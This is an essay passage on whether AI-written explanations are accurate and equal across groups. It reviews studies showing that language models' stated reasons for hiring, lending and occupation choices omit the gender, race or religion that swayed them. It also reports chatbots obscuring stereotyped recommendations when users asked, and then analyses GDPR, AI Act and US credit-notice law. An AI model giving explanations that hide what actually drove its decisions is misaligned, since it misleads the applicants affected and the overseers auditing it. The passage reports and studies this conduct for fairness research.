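Explanations can also be similar in style and equally accurate in their details across groups, yet hide that a person's group affected the decision. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

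Matton and colleagues measure faithfulness by comparing two numbers for each concept in a question, such as gender or age. One is the concept's causal effect (CE), or how much the model's answers shift when only that concept changes. The other is the explanation-implied effect (EE), or how often the explanations cite it as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between them:

$$\mathcal{F}(x) = \text{corr}\big(\text{CE}(x), \text{EE}(x)\big)$$

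The researchers collected 50 responses to each version of a question to distinguish real shifts in the answers from random variation. On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o, with wide margins of error. The two GPT models' explanations almost always cited people's behavior and omitted their identity, regardless of how much identity had affected the answer.

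An explanation that omits an influence on the answer does not always conceal prejudice. When asked whether a rich man or a low-income man was incompetent, GPT-4o nearly always replied that it could not tell. When the information about wealth was removed, it often picked one of them. The wealth labels had probably triggered behavior learned in training to avoid stereotyped answers, but GPT-4o's explanations cited only the ambiguity of the question.

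Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found similar omissions in hiring. When they added realistic details such as a company's description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. None of the justifications they examined mentioned race or gender. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic cue changed, without ever acknowledging the cue in its reasoning.

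Their remedy changes the decision rather than the explanation. They found the directions in a model's internal activity that distinguish the groups, and moved every candidate to the midpoint between the groups along those directions. This reduced differences in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1. Once race no longer affects the decision, an explanation does not need to mention race to be complete.

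Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such omissions:

1. A language model reads a few applications and suggests features that might affect decisions, such as gender or a formal tone.
2. It writes two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasons.
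4. The researchers count how many decisions flip in each direction, and how often the reasons cite the feature.

They report a hidden bias if significantly more decisions flip one way than the other and the reasons cite the feature in at most 30% of the flipped cases. Random flips should go both ways about equally often, so this test, unlike Veldanda's, helps avoid mistaking them for bias.

Across hiring, loans and university admissions, the seven models showed hidden effects of roughly 1.5 to 6 percentage points. All 22 gender effects favoured women and all 21 effects of race or ethnicity favoured minorities, though many of these come from different tests of the same bias. A third of the effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single result.

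In one loan case, Claude Sonnet 4 refused an applicant and approved another who was identical except for religion. Its explanation for the refusal described the debts as too serious, while its explanation for the approval described the same debts as outweighed by creditworthiness. Each explanation looks reasonable alone, so an applicant who received only the refusal could not discover the problem. The same is true for a man or a White applicant who loses out because of a hidden preference for others.

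Language can also have a hidden effect. Gemma 3 27B's loan approval rate was 4.8 percentage points higher when the application indicated good English and 4.4 points higher when its tone was formal, usually without the model citing either as a reason. In GPT-3.5, the researchers found six significant biases in English (four of them hidden), one hidden bias in Arabic and none in Russian. Findings from an audit in English may therefore not apply to a bank's letters in other languages.

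Grok 4.1 Fast was the most open of the seven models, mentioning one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But Arcuschin and colleagues count any discussion of a feature's relevance as a mention, including a statement that it is not a factor. A model that was influenced by race would therefore pass their test even if its explanation included a false denial. Such an explanation would be more misleading than one that didn't mention race.

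Some explanations mention group membership for some people but not others. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) describes models that choose an occupation for a person in a photograph and justify the choice. Most justifications relied on generic traits such as a professional demeanour, but some cited perceived demographic markers, more often for some groups than for others.

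The results also depend on how researchers indicate the group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names, dialect, earlier conversation and explicit statements. A single cue gave a different direction of bias from the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. Names produced little average difference between Black and White users, but dialect often produced a difference. Swapping names, as Veldanda did, may therefore miss inequalities that people encounter when they write in their own words.

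### When should an explanation adapt to its reader?

Giving everyone the same text would not make explanations equal, because readers differ in what they find clear. The woman who earns £30,000 and owes £12,000 might ask for a letter in plain English. "You earn £30,000. With £45,000, you would have got the loan" is easier to follow than a paragraph about her score, and just as accurate. But the bank treats her unequally if it tells other applicants that they could have reduced their debts instead and leaves this out of her letter. It also treats her unequally if it writes that income "may have" affected the decision when it knows that income did.

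The bank's reason for adapting the letter also matters. If she asks for Spanish or large print, the bank is responding to a need she has expressed. If it simplifies letters to people with certain names, it is using a proxy for race or sex to guess what they can understand, and will often be wrong. Dialect is a harder case because it comes from her own writing, but someone who writes in African American English may read standard English well. The bank could offer both versions and let her choose.

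A user can only object to an adaptation if she knows about it. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, found that chatbots gave racially stereotyped recommendations whether users had revealed their race deliberately or not, and obscured this when users asked. They argue that chatbots should disclose when a user's identity has influenced a recommendation.

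A bank can prevent most of these problems by deciding what each letter will say before the language model writes it. The bank's scoring model would supply the main reasons and the changes that would have led to a loan, staff would add how to appeal, and the language model would choose only the wording. The bank could then check every letter against the same list. This does not work if the language model also makes the decision, because its explanation may omit what mattered. The bank would then have to alter the details that suggest an applicant's group in real applications and see which decisions change.

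## Does any law require fair explanations?

Philosophers disagree about whether people have a moral right to an explanation, but many people already have a legal right to one. European and American law both require lenders to give true reasons for refusing a loan. European law also requires an explanation that the applicant can understand, whereas a short list of factors is enough under American law. None of the duties below expressly requires explanations to be equally good for different groups.

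| Duty to explain | Must it be accurate? | Must it be intelligible? | Must it be equal across groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation, Article 15 | Yes | Yes | No express rule |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Probably | Yes | No express rule |
| US Regulation B | Yes | To a limited extent | No express rule |

### The General Data Protection Regulation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. A bank, for example, may still make them if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person consents. When the bank relies on a contract or consent, the person can give her side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 lets her request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

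Lawyers long disputed whether this amounted to a right to have one's own decision explained, because the phrase "explanation of the decision" appears only in the regulation's preamble, which is not binding. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received indicated very good credit, although the assessment had found her not creditworthy.

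The Court ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". The word "actually" makes accuracy part of the duty, and the firm had to explain how it had reached the real result. At the imaginary bank, a surrogate would have approved 25 of the 100 women whom the model refused, so the surrogate's account of those refusals would fail this test.

The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and that a company must explain even a complicated model. It suggested that the Austrian court might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different, which is a counterfactual explanation.

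This suggestion leaves open which counterfactual the bank should choose, but another part of the ruling limits the choice. The explanation must let the applicant understand which of her personal data the bank used. If the bank counts debt more heavily against women, it has used her sex, so a letter that mentions only her income should fail this requirement. If the bank instead deducts points for part-time work, a proxy for sex, it can satisfy the requirement by naming part-time work, and she has to notice the connection with sex herself.

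An applicant may also be unable to check the explanation. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had recommended giving the woman the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt that list. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. A bank therefore can't refuse to explain its model just by calling it secret, but an applicant may have to rely on an official to confirm that the explanation is true.

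### The AI Act

The GDPR's right to an explanation depends on the decision being automated. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies on it heavily. But if a loan officer treats the score as one consideration among several, the applicant may have no such right.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, including those used for credit scoring, hiring, university admissions, and life and health insurance. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, an affected person who believes the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights is entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

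The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that this may limit the article's practical effect. The effect may be smaller still for consumer loans, because a new Consumer Credit Directive entitles borrowers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of an automated credit assessment. EU countries had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026.

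Article 86 does not use the word "accurate". BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the Court's reading of the GDPR should also apply to Article 86, since both laws concern a right to explanation and use the word "meaningful". The argument is persuasive, because a false account of a system's role could hardly be meaningful. BEUC also wants companies to explain decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons if they refuse to explain.

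It is unclear who can use Article 86 today. In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), this postponed the main rules for the systems Article 86 covers, including the rules that classify them as high-risk, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amended text, marked up in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not postpone Article 86 itself, so it has applied since 2 August 2026.

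However, Article 111 of the same text exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules start to apply, unless the design later changes significantly. Read literally, the exemption covers every credit-scoring system now in use, so no applicant could yet rely on Article 86 against a private bank. Even after December 2027, a bank could avoid the duty by keeping its old model. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply.

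A court might instead decide that the exemption covers only the technical requirements for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes it mainly in those terms, as letting manufacturers keep selling an unchanged design. On this narrower reading, people could already demand explanations under Article 86. The wording favours the literal reading, but the purpose of the article favours the narrower one.

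The Act comes closest to addressing equality between groups in its rules on technical documentation. Providers will have to record how accurate a high-risk system is for the specific groups on which they intend it to be used, but not how accurate its explanations are for each group.

### Credit refusals in the United States

Since 1976, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled Americans to the reasons for a credit refusal. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires lenders to give specific "principal reasons". A lender may not just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

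Shanklin and colleagues report that, under the regulation's official interpretation, the lender's reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason for the decision. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, so an applicant could receive a lawful notice and still not know what to change.

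The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. In 2023, it issued another circular on the sample forms that lenders use for these notices.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* shows the withdrawal of the 2022 circular, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 one. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the bureau did not question the content of any of the withdrawn documents. The bureau withdrew them mainly because its new policy was to avoid issuing guidance.

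The statute and the official interpretation remain in force, so a bank with a complex model must still give accurate reasons. However, the regulator's express statement that complexity makes no difference to this duty is no longer in effect.

Some states have added their own rights. Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act, which took effect in July 2025, lets people ask why automated profiling led to an important decision about them. Where feasible, the company must also tell them what they could do to get a different decision. This is one of the few laws to mention recourse directly, but it exempts most banks and credit unions. States also have limited room to regulate credit refusals, because the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act bars state rules on subjects covered by the duties it places on those who take adverse action against a consumer (Federal Register, 2025).

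### Testing one refusal letter

The biased score from earlier shows how these rules would work. It is 2 × income − 3 × debt for men and 2 × income − 4 × debt for women. The woman who earns £46,000 and owes £12,000 scored 44, 10 short of the pass mark. Suppose both Regulation B and the GDPR apply to the bank, and she has asked for an explanation.

| Reason given | Regulation B | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
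| "You did not reach our qualifying score." | Fails because it is too vague | Fails because it does not show which data the bank used |
| "You have not been in your job long enough." | Fails because the model does not use this | Fails for the same reason |
| "Your income." | Probably fails, since her income is above average | Fails because it omits her debts and sex |
| "Your debts." | Disputable | Fails because it omits her income and sex |
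| "We used your income, debts and sex. Each £1,000 of debt costs a woman 4 points and a man 3. With £2,500 less debt, you would have got the loan." | Passes | Passes |

The letter about income shows that a true statement can support a poor reason. The applicant would have got the loan with £5,000 more income. But she already earns more than the average applicant, who earns £40,000, so her income raised her score relative to the average.

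Whether "your debts" satisfies Regulation B depends on how the bank identifies the principal reasons. The official interpretation does not prescribe a method, but it gives two examples, one of which compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants. By that method, she does better than average on income, with 92 points compared to 80. She does worse only on debt, for which she loses 48 points and the average applicant loses 35. Sex is not in the comparison because the bank did not score it separately.

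She could reply that the interpretation covers factors the bank "considered" as well as those it scored. Her argument seems stronger than the bank's. Shanklin and colleagues explain that Congress intended these notices partly to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must state their reasons are less likely to use unlawful ones. The notices would not do this if the bank could hide a different rule for women by calling it "debts".

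More sophisticated methods can hide it too. Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that compares a refused applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in their scores among the possible reasons, and lists those that contribute most. Suppose the reference is a woman who earns £50,000 and owes £10,000. She scores 60, and the 16-point difference splits into 8 for income and 8 for debt. Sex contributes nothing because the applicant is also a woman.

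A reference man with the same income and debts scores 70. The 26-point difference then splits into 11 for sex, 8 for income and 7 for debt, so sex becomes the main reason for her refusal. A bank that always compared women with approved women could apply the procedure correctly and never discover that it had a discriminatory rule to disclose. Regulators could prevent this by requiring lenders to check whether the listed reasons change when the reference profile is from another group.

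The fully accurate letter meets the bank's duty to explain, but it also gives the woman strong evidence of sex discrimination. The bank would have to change its model to avoid the claim.

### Could discrimination law reach unequal explanations?

A duty to give accurate explanations already prevents some unequal treatment. If a bank gives false reasons to 25 women and 5 men it refused, all 30 have a complaint, and correcting every letter would also close the gap in accuracy between women and men. Discrimination law would add the most protection where every letter meets the legal minimum but one group gets a better explanation. For example, the bank might tell men the easiest way to qualify next time and send women only the word "debts".

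If the bank did this because of the applicants' sex, American law would probably forbid it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in "any aspect of a credit transaction", and Regulation B defines such a transaction to include an applicant's dealings with a lender about an application. It would be hard to argue that this excludes refusal notices. The same reasoning could apply if a language model wrote worse letters to applicants because it inferred from their names that they were women.

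Most of the gaps that researchers have measured are unintended, and the explainer may not use sex at all. Until recently, an American applicant might have relied on the effects test in Regulation B, which could make a neutral practice unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. According to Shanklin and colleagues, a final rule in 2026 removed that test but kept the ban on treating people differently. The bureau cannot rewrite the statute, so an applicant could still ask a court to read it more broadly, but the regulation would no longer support her argument.

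European law gives her a better argument. Its equal-treatment directives cover race and sex in access to services such as banking. They ban indirect discrimination, in which a neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. Worse explanations could be such a disadvantage, because they make it harder to contest a refusal or qualify next time. The GDPR also requires companies to provide information about automated decisions in order to ensure "fair and transparent processing", and a court might read that phrase to include fairness between groups.

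The bank could reply that the directives protect access to a loan, and that a letter sent after the refusal does not affect access. It could also point out that a gap found with one measure of accuracy may vanish or reverse with another. Finally, it could argue that its explainer is the best one available, but that defence would fail if the applicant showed that another explainer closed the gap without major drawbacks. An expert could test this without changing the bank's model.

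Applicants would have difficulty getting the evidence, since each sees only her own letter. Regulators are in a better position because data protection authorities can demand all the information they need from a company, and Article 77 of the AI Act lets equality bodies obtain documents about high-risk systems and request technical tests. The Digital Omnibus added Article 4a, which allows companies to process sensitive data such as race when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain kinds of bias. A bank might use this article to compare its letters across racial groups, but it does not require anyone to look for bias.

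No court appears to have decided whether unequal explanations are themselves discriminatory. Even BEUC, which argues for a strong right to explanation, presents explanations as a way to discover discriminatory decisions and does not claim that a worse explanation is itself discriminatory. Until a court rules, a woman who receives a poor explanation is more likely to succeed by arguing that it is false, vague or incomplete than by arguing that men get better ones.
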